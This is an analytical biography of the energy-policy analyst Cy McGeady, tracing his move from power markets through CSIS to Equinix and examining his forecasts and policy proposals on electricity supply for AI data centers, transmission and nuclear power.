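# Cy McGeady's career and his work on electricity for AI data centers

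## Education, power-market jobs, CSIS and Equinix

Cy McGeady is an American electric-power analyst and the head of energy policy at Equinix, a company that leases space in its data centers to other businesses. He was previously a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, D.C. At CSIS, he wrote about renewed growth in American electricity demand and the power that artificial intelligence (AI) data centers would need.

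McGeady is a former CSIS fellow, though people still describe him as a current one. By March 17, 2026, CSIS had put the label "Former Fellow" beside his name on *Great Power Competition*, an article he wrote with Rebecca Riess, a CSIS intern. The confusion arises because CSIS did not rewrite the author notes on his old articles, and one web page can carry both the new label and a sentence introducing him as a fellow.

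### Education and jobs in the power markets

The fullest public account of McGeady's career is a short speaker biography from the Clean Energy Buyers Association (CEBA), which was online by May 5, 2026. He has a BA in economics from the University of Rochester and is studying for an MA in liberal arts at St. John's College. The years of his studies are not public. By the time of that biography he had worked in electric power for "over a decade", so he must have started by about 2016.

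Before CSIS, McGeady worked at the energy data firms Genscape and Wood Mackenzie, according to the trade news site Broadband Breakfast (2026) in *Equinix's Cy McGeady, Who Called Power AI's Binding Constraint, Joins Ratepayer Fights*. CEBA names no employer before CSIS. Genscape's power business started with real-time monitoring of power markets and grew into analytics and software, according to a Wood Mackenzie staff biography, *Chris Seiple*. It also sold short-term forecasts from a team of analysts and meteorologists, according to another, *Brian McIntosh*. Wood Mackenzie bought Genscape in 2019 and kept many of its employees. McGeady may have moved between the firms through that purchase, but his dates and job titles at both are missing from the public record.

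His CEBA biography does list the kinds of work he has done, in the industry's own shorthand:

- **Project development** means taking a power plant or battery from an idea to the start of construction. The developer has to secure land, permits, a grid connection, finance and usually a buyer for the electricity.
- **Origination** is the search for that buyer and the negotiation of a long contract. Microsoft's agreement to buy power from 336 megawatts of Irish wind farms, which McGeady and Riess mention, is the kind of deal an originator works on.
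- **Generation and load asset management** is the job of running electrical equipment as a business. On the generation side, a manager decides when a plant should run and how to sell its output. "Load" is the industry's word for consumption, so a load asset is a large user, such as a factory, whose manager buys its power and may cut its use when prices jump.
- **Price and congestion modeling** is forecasting what electricity will cost at particular places on the grid, and why the cost differs from one place to the next.

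Only the modeling on the list is obviously work for a data firm. Developers, originators and asset managers usually work for companies that build, own or trade power, so the list probably includes work for at least one employer that no public biography names.

### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and congestion

Two easily confused units matter for following McGeady's work on data centers. A gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), measures power, the rate at which a city or a data center draws electricity at a given moment. A terawatt-hour (TWh), or one million megawatt-hours (MWh), measures energy used over time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a data center drawing one GW all year uses 8.76 TWh.

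Data centers rarely draw their maximum power around the clock. McGeady and Riess assume 70 percent use, so a 1 GW data center would use about 6 TWh a year. At that rate, France's 2024 net exports of 89 TWh would equal the annual use of 14 such data centers, though there may be no surplus on some winter evenings. In the same article, they cite an International Energy Agency estimate that all the world's data centers use 415 TWh a year, equal to a steady draw of about 47 GW.

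Where a data center draws its power matters as well as how much, because transmission lines can be congested. Suppose a windy county has 1,500 MW of plants that can generate at $20 per MWh, while a distant city has gas plants that run at $50 per MWh. The county uses 300 MW and the city 800 MW. If the line between them could carry all 800 MW, the county's plants would supply both places, and both would pay $20 per MWh.

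But the line can carry only 500 MW. Once it is full, the city has to run its own gas plants for the remaining 300 MW, and one more MWh of demand there costs $50 to meet. In most organized American markets, the wholesale price at each location follows the cost of supplying one more MWh there. So the county pays $20, the city pays $50, and the $30 difference is the price of congestion.

City buyers pay the higher price on all 800 MW, so an hour of electricity costs them $40,000 instead of $16,000. The more expensive gas generation accounts for $9,000 of the extra $24,000. The other $15,000 comes from the 500 MW that enters the line at $20 and leaves at $50, and market rules determine who receives that money.

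A 200 MW data center running at full power would pay about $53 million more a year for electricity in the city than in the county if the price gap never closed. A new wind farm in the county earns $20 per megawatt-hour when it might have earned $50 in the city. Adding 300 MW of capacity to the line would eliminate the gap. Congestion modelers try to predict how often the line will fill and whether anyone will enlarge it. Genscape's former staff included specialists in this work. Wood Mackenzie's *Matthew Boyda* profiles a manager who was in charge of a congestion forecasting tool for North American markets.

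### CSIS and the move to Equinix

At CSIS, McGeady was part of the Energy Security and Climate Change Program. Joseph Majkut, a specialist in climate science and policy, has directed it since September 2021, when he arrived from the Niskanen Center, another think tank (CSIS, 2021). According to his CSIS biography, *Joseph Majkut*, the program studies the geopolitics of energy and climate change and looks for ways to cut emissions that also suit American economic and strategic priorities. When the energy analyst Clay Seigle joined in January 2025, Majkut said the program covered the "critical intersections between energy markets, geopolitics, and security" (CSIS, 2025).

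On November 25, 2026, CSIS listed seven staff members and 23 non-resident affiliates in the group, and McGeady was not among them. The group still covers the grid. In September 2026 it hosted a White House power official for *Powering America*, a CSIS event on the grid and the affordability of electricity.

No public source gives the exact dates McGeady joined and left CSIS, but his articles there narrow both down. The earliest seems to be *Can Power Markets Address the Capacity Adequacy Question?*, which he wrote as an associate fellow while the Texas legislature was debating a power-plant bill in the first half of 2023. He was still an associate fellow when he wrote *Assessing Electric Transmission's Cost Allocation Dilemma*, which describes the state of a project "as of May 2023" and so must date from that month or later.

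By January 26, 2024, McGeady was a fellow at CSIS, the title given in his commentary *Winter Reliability, A Growing Not Passing Problem*. It was one of nine commentaries he wrote that year for *The Power Line*, a newsletter series that CSIS paid for from general funds. The World Economic Forum's author page, *Cy McGeady*, still listed him as an associate fellow in November 2024.

In 2025 he wrote two papers on AI and electricity with Majkut, Barath Harithas and Karl Smith, including a report (McGeady, Majkut and colleagues, 2025). The last article to describe him as a current fellow appears to be the one he wrote with Riess, which mentions the "recent Iberian blackout" of April 2025. He therefore left CSIS sometime between spring 2025 and March 17, 2026.

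McGeady was at Equinix by May 5, 2026, but it is unknown whether he went there straight from CSIS. Equinix says it has 280 data centers in 77 markets and more than 10,500 customers. CEBA describes his job as leading the company's power-sector policy. Equinix has advertised for a public policy manager to spot energy policies that could affect its business plans, develop its positions on them, and work with politicians and officials on getting enough power for present and future sites. That post is not known to be his, but it gives some idea of what such work involves. McGeady now works for a large buyer of electricity with a direct interest in its price, which is relevant when comparing his recent statements with those he made at CSIS.

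### Grid operators and ratepayers

His two 2023 articles cover grid reliability and the cost of long power lines. Together they introduce most of the institutions that matter to his later work, though neither mentions AI or data centers.

A grid operator keeps the supply of electricity equal to demand, moment by moment, across a region. It tells power plants when to run, manages the queue of new plants waiting to connect, and in much of the country runs the wholesale market where plants sell their output. PJM does this for all or part of 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, including Virginia's cluster of data centers, and ERCOT does it for most of Texas.

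When electricity supply falls short, the grid operator has to cut off some customers to keep the whole system from collapsing, which engineers call load shedding. This happened in Texas in February 2021, during Winter Storm Uri. McGeady wrote for CSIS that 69 percent of Texans lost power and that estimates of the cost to the state ranged from $80 billion to $130 billion. The storm had knocked out 31 GW of gas, coal and nuclear plants. In January 2024, Texas met a record winter demand of 78 GW, with only 7 GW of such plants out of service. McGeady attributed this partly to better protection of equipment against cold and partly to the roughly 7.4 GW of new supply that ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, had connected in 2023.

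A 2023 Texas bill would have spent $18 billion on ten gas plants to provide backup power in rare emergencies, with guaranteed returns for their owners. The cost would have fallen on ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay a utility's regulated electricity prices, which is nearly everyone. McGeady called the bill "a blunt policy instrument". He argued that the money had no connection to price signals and would go to new plants when the clearest need was to winterize existing plants and gas pipelines.

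He preferred a capacity market, an auction that pays power plant owners to have their plants available in a future year, separately from payment for the electricity they produce. Owners would compete for the money and could spend it on winter protection. He conceded that such auctions are hard to design, citing a dispute in PJM over penalties for plants that had failed to run in a storm. His preference for using prices to influence companies' decisions is in keeping with his earlier jobs in power markets.

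### How states and the federal government divide authority

Under the Federal Power Act, states decide what kinds of power plants they want, and state commissions set retail prices. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets. McGeady explained for CSIS that the process for funding a local line is fairly simple. A utility works out what it needs to build or repair and submits the cost to the state's public utilities commission. If the commission approves, the utility recovers the money through its rates.

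Long lines are harder because they fall under both state and federal authority. Regulators at both levels can be involved in planning a line, recovering its cost and choosing its route, according to *A New State Federal Cooperation Agenda for Regional and Interregional Transmission*, a 2021 paper from the National Regulatory Research Institute. That year, FERC and the state regulators' association, NARUC, set up a joint task force to address the problem.

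McGeady's two best examples show how differently the cost of power lines can be divided. In the Midwest, FERC let the grid operator MISO spread the roughly $10 billion cost of 18 projects over every utility in its northern region according to its share of electricity use. A utility with a tenth of the demand would pay about $1 billion. The formula is simple, but many utilities said they were paying too much, and some state officials objected to buying lines that would carry wind power for other states' climate goals. Massachusetts avoided that dispute. It wanted Canadian hydropower, so its ratepayers are paying for roughly 150 miles of new line in Maine, and FERC's cost-sharing rules were not involved.

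In 2011, FERC tried to make regional lines easier to build with Order No. 1000, which required regional planning and a defined method for sharing costs. McGeady thought the order had largely backfired. Regional projects now had to go through public planning, competition and disputes over who pays, while a utility could build a small local line much more easily. He cited an analysis by the Rocky Mountain Institute, an energy research group, in which local projects rose from 26 percent of transmission spending in PJM before 2014 to 71 percent afterwards. The timing alone does not prove that the order caused the shift. Macey and van Emmerick (2025), in *Towards a National Transmission Planning Authority*, reach a similar conclusion and add a motive. Utilities that own power plants can protect them from competition by not building the big lines that would relieve congestion and let in cheaper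 electricity.

In 2023, McGeady advised working with the states' authority, although Congress could override some of it. He argued that new transmission mostly follows from choices about generation, and that federal policy should start from the fact that states make those choices. A year later, he wrote in *Electric Demand Growth and a New Strategic Lens* that the sector would "remain largely shaped by localized planning and investment decisions", though he saw an important federal role in setting the conditions for them.

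Data centers have since put the division between state and federal authority in dispute. A state commission normally decides what a data center pays its local utility. A House bill from Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, would give FERC sole authority over retail rates for data centers larger than 50 MW, Broadband Breakfast reported in November 2026.

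## How his writing turned to AI data centers, 2024

McGeady began 2024 writing about power lines and winter storms, and by December he was writing about an AI race with China. The dates and titles of his nine *Power Line* commentaries, published from January 10 to December 19, are good evidence of when his focus changed. The reason is less certain, because he is not known to have explained it.

McGeady saw electricity as serving national strategy before he connected that view to AI. In January, in CSIS's *What Can Federal Authority Do for Transmission?*, he proposed that the Department of Energy (DOE) favor lines to industries that Congress had chosen to support when it designates transmission corridors of national interest. He named semiconductors, hydrogen, batteries, electric vehicles, critical minerals and defense, but not data centers. Later that month, in his winter reliability commentary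 for CSIS, he worried that utilities would turn away large new customers one by one, with nobody counting the refusals. He did not mention AI in that commentary or in CSIS's *What China, Germany, and Texas Tell Us about Capacity Adequacy*, a February paper in which he compared German, Chinese and Texan subsidies for plants that can run on demand.

Around that time, CSIS hosted a conversation on sustained growth in electricity demand with Rob Gramlich, president of the consultancy Grid Strategies, and Brian Janous, a former vice president of energy at Microsoft. McGeady came closest to explaining his new interest on March 28, when he wrote that the lesson of the talk was that demand growth had "national strategic importance". He attributed the growth to AI data centers, federal support for manufacturing, and the switch from fuel to electricity in cars, buildings and factories.

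By May, AI was part of what he called a "paradigm shift" in the power sector. In CSIS's *The EPA Power Plant Rule amid Demand Growth*, he estimated that the country would need up to 266 GW of new supply if a federal emissions rule closed most coal plants. Up to 188 GW would replace the retired coal plants, and 78 GW would meet ten years of growth in peak demand.

Developers had asked to connect far more than that, about 1,570 GW, but McGeady counted only the effective capacity of wind and solar, the share of maximum output that planners rely on when demand peaks. That share was 38 percent for wind and 30 percent for solar. He then adjusted for developers having completed only 19 percent of past projects. That left about 88 GW of wind and solar, a third of the need. He excluded more than 1,000 GW of proposed batteries from that total, so the real gap would be smaller, although most batteries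 run for only a few hours.

In August, CSIS published his commentary on PJM's capacity prices, *Soaring Capacity Prices and Changing Economics of Electric Reliability*. His next two commentaries, published on September 24 and October 4, had "AI" in their titles. The rest of the field was moving the same way. Demand growth dominated the state regulators' summer meeting, according to RTO Insider's *Demand Growth Takes Center Stage at NARUC Summer Policy Summit* (2024). Axios' *Biden team looks to ease AI-climate collision* (2024) reported that the White House set up a task force on AI data centers in September.

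### Powering the Commanding Heights

McGeady made his full case in October 2024 in the CSIS policy brief *Powering the Commanding Heights*. Its three main recommendations are faster permitting, more nuclear power and large transmission projects. The Clean Grid Initiative helped fund the brief, alongside CSIS's general funds.

He started from the premise that both parties want the United States to lead in certain industries for security as well as profit. He argued that three of these industries, semiconductors, AI and batteries, use unusually large amounts of electricity, so a country that cannot supply it will fail at its industrial policy. American energy strategy had focused on oil for decades, and he wanted it to focus on electricity instead.

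The chip industry has used fairly little electricity, about 11 TWh in 2018 compared with 146 TWh for the chemical industry. But a single Arizona site owned by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could eventually draw 1,200 MW, or roughly 10 TWh a year.

His battery estimate has two problems. Academic studies suggested that making one kilowatt-hour of battery capacity takes 44 kilowatt-hours of energy, and forecasters expected American factories to make 1,000 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year by 2030. Multiplying the two gives 44 TWh a year, or 1.1 percent of the roughly 4,000 TWh of electricity the country uses annually, but the brief gives 0.68 percent. McGeady also treated all 44 TWh as electricity, although he had explained that battery factories also burn natural gas.

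Data centers account for most of the growth he expected in the three industries, and most of the uncertainty. The federal government did not collect figures on their electricity use, which he called a "glaring gap". Estimates for 2022 and 2023 ranged from 130 to 200 TWh. *The Climate and Sustainability Implications of Generative AI* (Olivetti, 2025) cites a later figure from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory within that range, 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, or about 176 TWh.

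McGeady cited forecasts for 2030 that varied very widely. In its high case, the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, projected that data centers would add as much as 252 TWh of annual demand. Boston Consulting Group expected 260 TWh, and Goldman Sachs, at what he called "the extreme end", expected 650 TWh.

The Goldman figure covers the whole world, so it does not belong in that list. Davenport, Singer and colleagues (2024), in *AI, data centers and the coming US power demand surge*, give 650 TWh as their middle estimate of global growth. They expect data centers in the United States to use 398 TWh in 2030, with a low case of 276 and a high case of 533. Their growth rates imply about 150 TWh in 2023, so the American increase would be about 250 TWh, almost the same as in the other two forecasts. Goldman has since raised its forecast for data center growth between 2023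 and 2030, from 160 percent in April 2024 to 220 percent in *GS SUSTAIN* (Goldman Sachs, 2026).

Forecasts differ mainly because nobody knows how much efficiency will improve, or what buyers will do with the savings. Between 2015 and 2019, data centers nearly tripled the work they did while their electricity use stayed flat, according to Davenport and colleagues. Across three generations of Nvidia AI servers, the power needed per unit of computing fell by about 85 percent, but each server's maximum draw rose from 6.5 to 14.3 kilowatts. A company will therefore use more electricity if it replaces its old servers one for one, but much less if it buys only enough new ones to do the same work.

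Dominion Energy expected 10.5 GW of new data center demand in Virginia by 2038. McGeady converted this to nearly 91 TWh a year, which assumes every data center runs at full power all year. At 70 percent of full power, the rate he later used with Riess, it would be about 64 TWh. He warned in CSIS's *Strategic Perspectives on U.S. Electric Demand Growth* that one developer may approach several utilities about the same project, which inflates the utilities' demand totals.

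### Do the low cases add up?

McGeady's answer to all this uncertainty was to look at the sectors together. A weak result in one could "easily be offset" by a strong result in another, he wrote, and even the low cases combined would beat the near-zero growth of the previous two decades. He did not publish the sum, but the lowest figures in the brief allow a rough version:

| Source of new demand | Low case in the brief | TWh added |
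|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Growth by 2026 | 60 |
| Electric vehicles | 60 TWh in 2030, up from 8 in 2023 | 52 |
| Heating and cooling in buildings | Growth by 2034 | 30 |
| Switching factories to electricity | Growth by 2034 | 16 |
| **Total** | | **158** |

The brief has no low case for chips or batteries, so this table leaves them out. The low cases total about 4 percent of national consumption. Even if all of that demand arrived by 2030, it alone would raise consumption by roughly 0.55 percent a year, close to the 0.5 percent annual growth from 2001 to 2024 that McGeady used in his other CSIS paper.

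They come on top of growth in the rest of the economy. At the CSIS talk, McGeady put American consumption at about 3,500 TWh in 2000 and 4,000 TWh in 2023, according to S&P Global. Data centers accounted for perhaps 150 TWh of that increase, and everything else for around 350 TWh, or 15 TWh a year. Seven more years at that pace would bring the total increase to about 265 TWh, or 0.9 percent a year. Replacing the 60 TWh with Goldman's low case for American data centers would raise that to about 1.1 percent. So McGeady's conclusion holds, provided the rest of the economy keeps using more electricity, but growth of about 1 percent a year is much too slow to call a boom.

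His claim that sectors will offset each other is weaker, because they are linked. Much of the demand for advanced chips comes from AI. McGeady wrote that sales of electric vehicles would determine the scale of battery manufacturing, and those sales also determine how much electricity drivers use for charging. Chips, batteries and electric vehicles all relied on federal subsidies that a later Congress could cut. An AI slump or a change in subsidy policy would therefore affect several sectors at once. These links don't change the sum of the low cases, but they make that outcome more likely than it would be if the sectors were independent. S&P Global Commodity Insights' *US National Power Demand Study* (2025), an industry study, also treats the diversity of sources as a reason for confidence, so the same caution applies to it.

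Forecasts have since moved down as well as up. PJM lowered its demand outlook only weeks after an auction in which buyers secured supply because they expected demand to boom, according to the Kleinman Center's *Planning the Grid in an Age of Uncertain Demand Growth*.

### The additionality dispute

Brian Deese and Lisa Hansmann proposed a "National AI Additionality Framework" in Heatmap's *America Needs an Energy Policy for AI*. Additionality is a requirement that a large user's electricity come from new clean power plants instead of existing ones. They thought data center owners should have to meet this requirement because their facilities were going to need so much electricity.

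They were responding to deals such as Amazon's purchase of a data center campus beside a Pennsylvania nuclear plant. Amazon could report low emissions because its electricity was nuclear. But the plant had been supplying other customers, and the region would probably burn more fossil fuel to replace that electricity. Deese and Hansmann added that local customers could pay up to $140 million more a year.

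Under their plan, the developer of any significant data center would have to secure new zero-emission power. It could build a plant on site or pay a utility a special rate to bring one onto the grid. A developer that did neither would pay into a DOE fund for clean power, transmission and scarce equipment such as transformers. The plan also included faster permits for the new projects.

McGeady rejected the idea in CSIS's *AI Additionality Is the Wrong Solution to a Real Problem*. Deese and Hansmann had borrowed additionality from the rules for a hydrogen tax credit, and he thought the comparison failed. Hydrogen producers accepted the rules in exchange for a generous subsidy, but AI companies were investing their own money, so additionality would penalize them without giving them anything in return.

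The two sides also drew opposite lessons from hydrogen. Deese and Hansmann pointed to companies that said they were ready to build more than 50 GW of clean hydrogen projects. McGeady said the country still produced almost no green hydrogen two years after the subsidy became law, and he blamed much of the delay on the fight over additionality. High production costs could also explain the delay.

His main objection was that clean power already had plenty of buyers. Suppose developers in a region can finish 1,000 MW of clean plants next year, however much anyone offers to pay. If a new rule requires data centers to buy 300 MW of that capacity, other buyers get only 700 MW and take the rest of their electricity from existing plants, including gas and coal. The data centers look cleaner, but the region has built no extra clean plants and its emissions are the same.

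The argument depends on supply being fixed. If higher prices led developers to finish 1,100 MW, the rule would have produced 100 MW of new clean power. Deese had himself described a shortage of supply in *The Next Front in the War Against Climate Change*, where he wrote that a record 32 GW of new clean capacity in 2023 was only about two-thirds of what the country's climate goal required. But McGeady had written in May that a project needs, among other things, a contract with a buyer before construction. A data center with an obligation to buy could therefore allow a project that has permits but no customer to go ahead.

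McGeady also described Deese and Hansmann's plan in stricter terms than their article did. He wrote that it would require data centers to match their electricity use with clean power hour by hour, a condition the article does not spell out for AI. He did not mention their proposal for faster permits, which was close to his own view. Neither Deese nor Hansmann appears to have replied to him in print.

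He wanted the government to remove the obstacles to new supply instead, and he said a bipartisan permitting bill then before Congress was an excellent starting point. That effort had stalled by December. Two years later the Senate passed a different permitting bill, and a House committee cleared it for a floor vote in early December 2026, Heatmap reported.

### Sharing the risk of new reactors

In September 2024 the power company Constellation announced that it would restart an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, with Microsoft buying all the electricity. McGeady took this as a sign that technology companies would pay extra for clean power available around the clock. In CSIS's *AI Makes Nuclear Viable, Not Yet Inevitable*, he noted that the Department of Energy thought a new reactor could sell electricity for $100 per MWh, comparable to what Microsoft was reportedly paying.

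Even if the price was acceptable, nobody was ordering new reactors, which McGeady attributed to the risk of cost overruns. The two newest American reactors, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, had come in $17 billion over budget. An overrun of that size could bankrupt a developer, technology companies did not want it on their books, and state regulators would not pass it on to ratepayers.

He therefore wanted the federal government to take on part of the risk. If private companies did not act on their own, he thought Washington should aim for final investment decisions, in which backers commit the money to build a project, on five to ten reactors within 24 to 36 months. To save time, the reactors would use the same design as Vogtle, the Westinghouse AP1000, and be built at existing nuclear sites. DOE had identified 54 operating or retired plants with room for about 60 GW. One study found that the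 next AP1000 could cost at least 25 percent less because workers and suppliers had learned from the first two.

The hardest part was the contract, and McGeady left it unfinished. If the government paid for every overrun, the builder would have little reason to control costs. He suggested dividing the risk among the government, utilities, construction firms and technology companies, but did not propose specific shares. On a $9 billion reactor that ran $4 billion over, for example, the government might pay $2 billion and the companies the other $2 billion. This kind of insurance makes a project easier to finance, but taxpayers would still bear part of the cost of a failure.

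By November 1 he was more pessimistic about private investment. In slides for a talk, *Nuclear Power's Role in Meeting Demand Growth* (McGeady, 2024), he counted only about 1.6 GW of committed nuclear capacity by the mid-2030s. Developers had announced at least 51 GW of new data centers since January 2023. He now called a fixed federal order the "only way forward" for the AP1000. He expected nuclear power to play a very limited part in the near to medium term, and gas to play a much larger one over the next five to ten years.

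Critics of the nuclear revival share his doubts about timing and raise other concerns. Pendleton, Levite and Dalton (2025), in *New Nuclear Responsibility*, point out that Vogtle was also seven years late and that a South Carolina project collapsed after its owners had spent more than $9 billion. The startup NuScale canceled six small reactors in Idaho in 2023 after costs rose and too few customers signed up. The country also lacks a permanent site for nuclear waste and enough trained workers, and federal insurance against overruns would solve neither problem. Some of the critics' concerns apply less to McGeady's plan. For example, several new designs need a special fuel that is in short supply, but the AP1000 uses ordinary reactor fuel.

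John Pendleton estimated in June 2026 that the technology companies' announced nuclear deals could supply about 13 GW by the mid-2030s if every one succeeded (Pendleton 2026, *Nuclear Won't Save the AI Buildout*). That is about eight times McGeady's 2024 count, which covered commitments rather than announcements. The 13 GW would still meet less than 20 percent of data center demand in 2035. The federal government had expanded loan guarantees and invested in Westinghouse, but no small modular reactor in the United States was fully licensed. Pendleton named no final decision to build a large reactor.

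McGeady's 24-month period ended in October 2026, and his 36-month period ends in October 2027. It is unclear whether any project has met his test. He and Pendleton disagree more deeply about speed. McGeady wanted a compressed schedule so that utilities facing urgent requests from data centers would have a nuclear option, while Pendleton wrote that "getting nuclear right is more important than getting it fast."

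### High-voltage lines in 1969 and 2024

McGeady thought a growing grid would need long-distance lines no matter which power plants supplied it. On December 11, 2024, he moderated a panel on building a "strategic scale grid" at a CSIS conference named after his October brief. Eight days later he published his last *Power Line* commentary for CSIS, *The Past and Present of Strategic Transmission Expansion* (2024).

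In it he compared two power-line projects. In 1969 the utility American Electric Power was building a network of 765-kilovolt lines, then a pioneering voltage. In December 2024 the Midwestern grid operator MISO approved $30 billion of projects centered on new lines of the same voltage. The new lines would run from Minnesota, Iowa and South Dakota to the old network in Indiana and Ohio.

One reason to use high-voltage lines is that they lose less energy when carrying the same power. The power a line carries depends on its voltage multiplied by its current, and the energy it loses as heat rises with the square of the current. Moving the same power at 765 kilovolts instead of 345 takes 45 percent as much current, so the same wire would lose about a fifth as much energy. One big line can also replace several small ones, which McGeady said makes better use of ratepayers' money.

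He argued that such lines are useful whatever Congress decides about energy, because large gas plants, AP1000 reactors, big wind farms and data centers drawing several gigawatts all need high-voltage connections. The Midwest was attracting data centers in 2024 partly because the 1969 network still had room. McGeady added that China was spending at least four times as much a year on transmission. His list of strategic industries in January had not included AI, but he now called it "strategic malpractice" to let disputes over energy tax credits delay the lines that AI would need.

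MISO had already put 40,000 staff hours and more than 300 meetings into its plan. The plan would probably still need FERC's approval for how it divided the cost, state approval of each route, and many permits that opponents could challenge in court. McGeady thought having every line running by the target of 2032 to 2035 would be "a considerable victory."

The comparison with 1969 also suggests a risk that he did not spell out, which is that demand can fall short of forecasts. American electricity use more than quadrupled between 1950 and 1970, and planners built for similar growth to continue. Use only doubled over the next twenty years, and it barely grew after 2000. The spare capacity that now attracts data centers exists because of that shortfall in demand, and earlier ratepayers helped pay for it.

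## The two 2025 papers with Majkut, Harithas and Smith

After relying on other people's forecasts of data center demand in 2024, McGeady helped make one in early 2025. He wrote two CSIS papers that year with Joseph Majkut, Barath Harithas and Karl Smith. *The AI Power Surge* estimates how much companies could spend on generative AI by 2030 and how much power their data centers would need. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published in March 2025, explains why that power would be hard to get and what the federal government should do about it.

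### The co-authors and OpenAI's funding

McGeady had written his *Power Line* commentaries alone. Neither paper states who did which part. Majkut has a doctorate in atmospheric and oceanic sciences and works on decisions under uncertainty, according to CSIS. Harithas was then a senior fellow in CSIS's economics program. He knew the chip trade and wrote about American export controls with a colleague, Schumacher, in *Where the Chips Fall*. Smith was an economic policy consultant specializing in AI. He had taught economics at the University of North Carolina and written a column for Bloomberg Opinion, and he is now a senior fellow at CSIS.

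The four also wrote a shorter CSIS piece, *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, with Navin Girishankar, president of the center's Economic Security and Technology Department. It turns the research into recommendations for the White House. All three pieces seem to date from the first months of 2025, so this looks like one project rather than a long partnership.

OpenAI funded both papers and helped fund the third piece, which also drew on CSIS's general funds. The company leads Stargate, a $500 billion data center project that the authors cite as a sign that demand will keep growing. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from most of their proposals. CSIS states that the views in its papers are the authors' alone.

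### From dollars to gigawatts

The model in *The AI Power Surge* has four steps:

1. The authors projected investment forward from census data for 2014 to 2024.
2. They converted the money into chips. Their unit is the "H100 equivalent", meaning whatever hardware does the work of one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2024. They assumed its price would fall 48 percent a year.
3. They converted the chips into power. An H100 equivalent needed 1,400 watts in 2024, and they expected it to need 249 watts in 2030.
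4. They subtracted old equipment as it wore out, at a fifth of the original amount each year. Ten gigawatts installed in 2026 would count as 8 GW in 2027 and as nothing by 2031.

The answer depends mostly on how long the surge in spending lasts. The shortest scenario is two years, like the dot-com boom, in which case the surge would have been ending as the paper came out. The middle scenario is five years, like the spread of the personal computer. The longest is eight years or more, like the Second Industrial Revolution, when electricity, cheap steel and the combustion engine changed how factories worked.

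In the longest scenario, cumulative spending reaches $2.35 trillion by 2030. AI data centers would need 84 GW, up from 4 GW in 2024. The 84 GW is about 11 percent of the country's 2024 peak demand and almost equal to the peak of the main Texas grid. The shorter joint piece gives a range of 40 to 90 GW.

The authors were worried about the supply of electricity, but thought the country could find both the money and the chips. Interest and depreciation on the equipment would reach $430 billion in 2030, compared with $7.3 trillion for American business as a whole. The chips would take 15 to 50 percent of the output of TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and would be available unless a war over Taiwan stopped production.

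Some of the arithmetic is wrong. The authors wrote that AI could cover the $430 billion by making software engineers 42 percent more productive, and they equated this with needing 40 percent fewer engineers. But a 42 percent gain lets a company do the same work with 30 percent fewer engineers, and it would take a 67 percent gain to need 40 percent fewer.

The efficiency figures don't match either. The authors gave the yearly improvement as 28 percent, but a fall from 1,400 to 249 watts in six years is 25 percent a year. At 28 percent, the 2030 figure would be 195 watts.

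The chip price matters more. The authors cited an estimate that performance per dollar triples every two years, which works out to a price fall of 42 percent a year, not 48. After six years, a dollar buys nearly twice as many chips at the 48 percent rate as at the 42 percent rate. Cheaper chips lower the cost of filling each gigawatt of data center, so the same budget creates more demand for power.

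McGeady and his co-authors projected that by 2030 companies would be spending roughly $500 billion and adding 39 GW a year, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. Stargate's $500 billion should buy a little over 9 GW by 2029, according to *AI energy use*, a list of the research group Epoch AI's work on the subject. That is about $55 billion per gigawatt. Unless hardware gets much cheaper, reaching 84 GW will cost far more than $2.35 trillion.

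Writing off old equipment gradually, by contrast, lowers the demand estimate, because a server that has lost half its value on paper still draws full power. If yearly additions grew steadily from 3 to 39 GW, and every machine ran for five years and then stopped, demand in 2030 would be about a third higher than with the gradual write-off.

### Speed-to-power

The March paper opens with the claim that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. Its main evidence is how developers choose sites. They look first at speed-to-power, the time a proposed data center must wait to get electricity, and care less about the price of power. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, the wait could be as long as seven years. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI rented truck-mounted gas generators instead of waiting for the grid, although they cost much more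 to run than a large power plant.

Suppose a company has $5 billion of equipment for a 150 MW data center, and the equipment loses its value evenly over five years. Waiting a year for a grid connection would cost the company $1 billion. Generators that cost $50 per MWh more than grid power would add only about $66 million a year.

The same sum can support the opposite conclusion. If power is so cheap next to chips, companies that can afford the chips will find a way to get the power. Ostrovsky (2026) makes this argument for Epoch AI in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, and thinks American supply will "probably" keep up with demand. Ostrovsky also uses Memphis as the example, because xAI got a 140 MW data center running there in 122 days. But nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby parts of Memphis after the turbines arrived.

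This would also be hard to do everywhere. A data center that makes its own gas power needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Turbines are scarce, and the agency expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW of data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Even if all of that were in the United States, it would cover at most a third of the 84 GW.

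McGeady and his co-authors were right that grid connections are valuable and slow to obtain. They also called access to advanced chips a secondary concern, which is less accurate now that the IEA reports a shortage of the memory that AI chips need. The IEA expects the shortage to last through at least the end of 2027.

### Why 1,318 GW was not enough

American power plants could produce a combined maximum of 1,318 GW, which was 172 GW more than in 2010, and demand had barely grown. McGeady and his coauthors explained that the country could still be short of power because planners could count on much less than the maximum at peak demand. To estimate the effective capacity, they used PJM's ratings: 95 percent for nuclear, 84 for coal, 78 for gas, 34 for onshore wind and 13 for solar.

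When a 1 GW coal plant closes, planners lose 840 MW of effective capacity. Replacing it takes about 1.1 GW of gas or 6.5 GW of solar. The solar farms would generate far more electricity a year, perhaps 14 TWh versus 3.7 TWh for a typical coal plant, but much of it would come when the grid already has plenty of power. The authors estimated that the country's effective capacity had been flat since 2010, and might have fallen, because wind and solar had replaced so much coal.

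They acknowledged that applying PJM's ratings to the whole country was a rough approximation. Solar would rate higher on a grid where demand peaks on summer afternoons. The ratings also change over time. In May 2024 McGeady had used a 30 percent rating for solar, at which 2.8 GW of solar would replace the coal plant.

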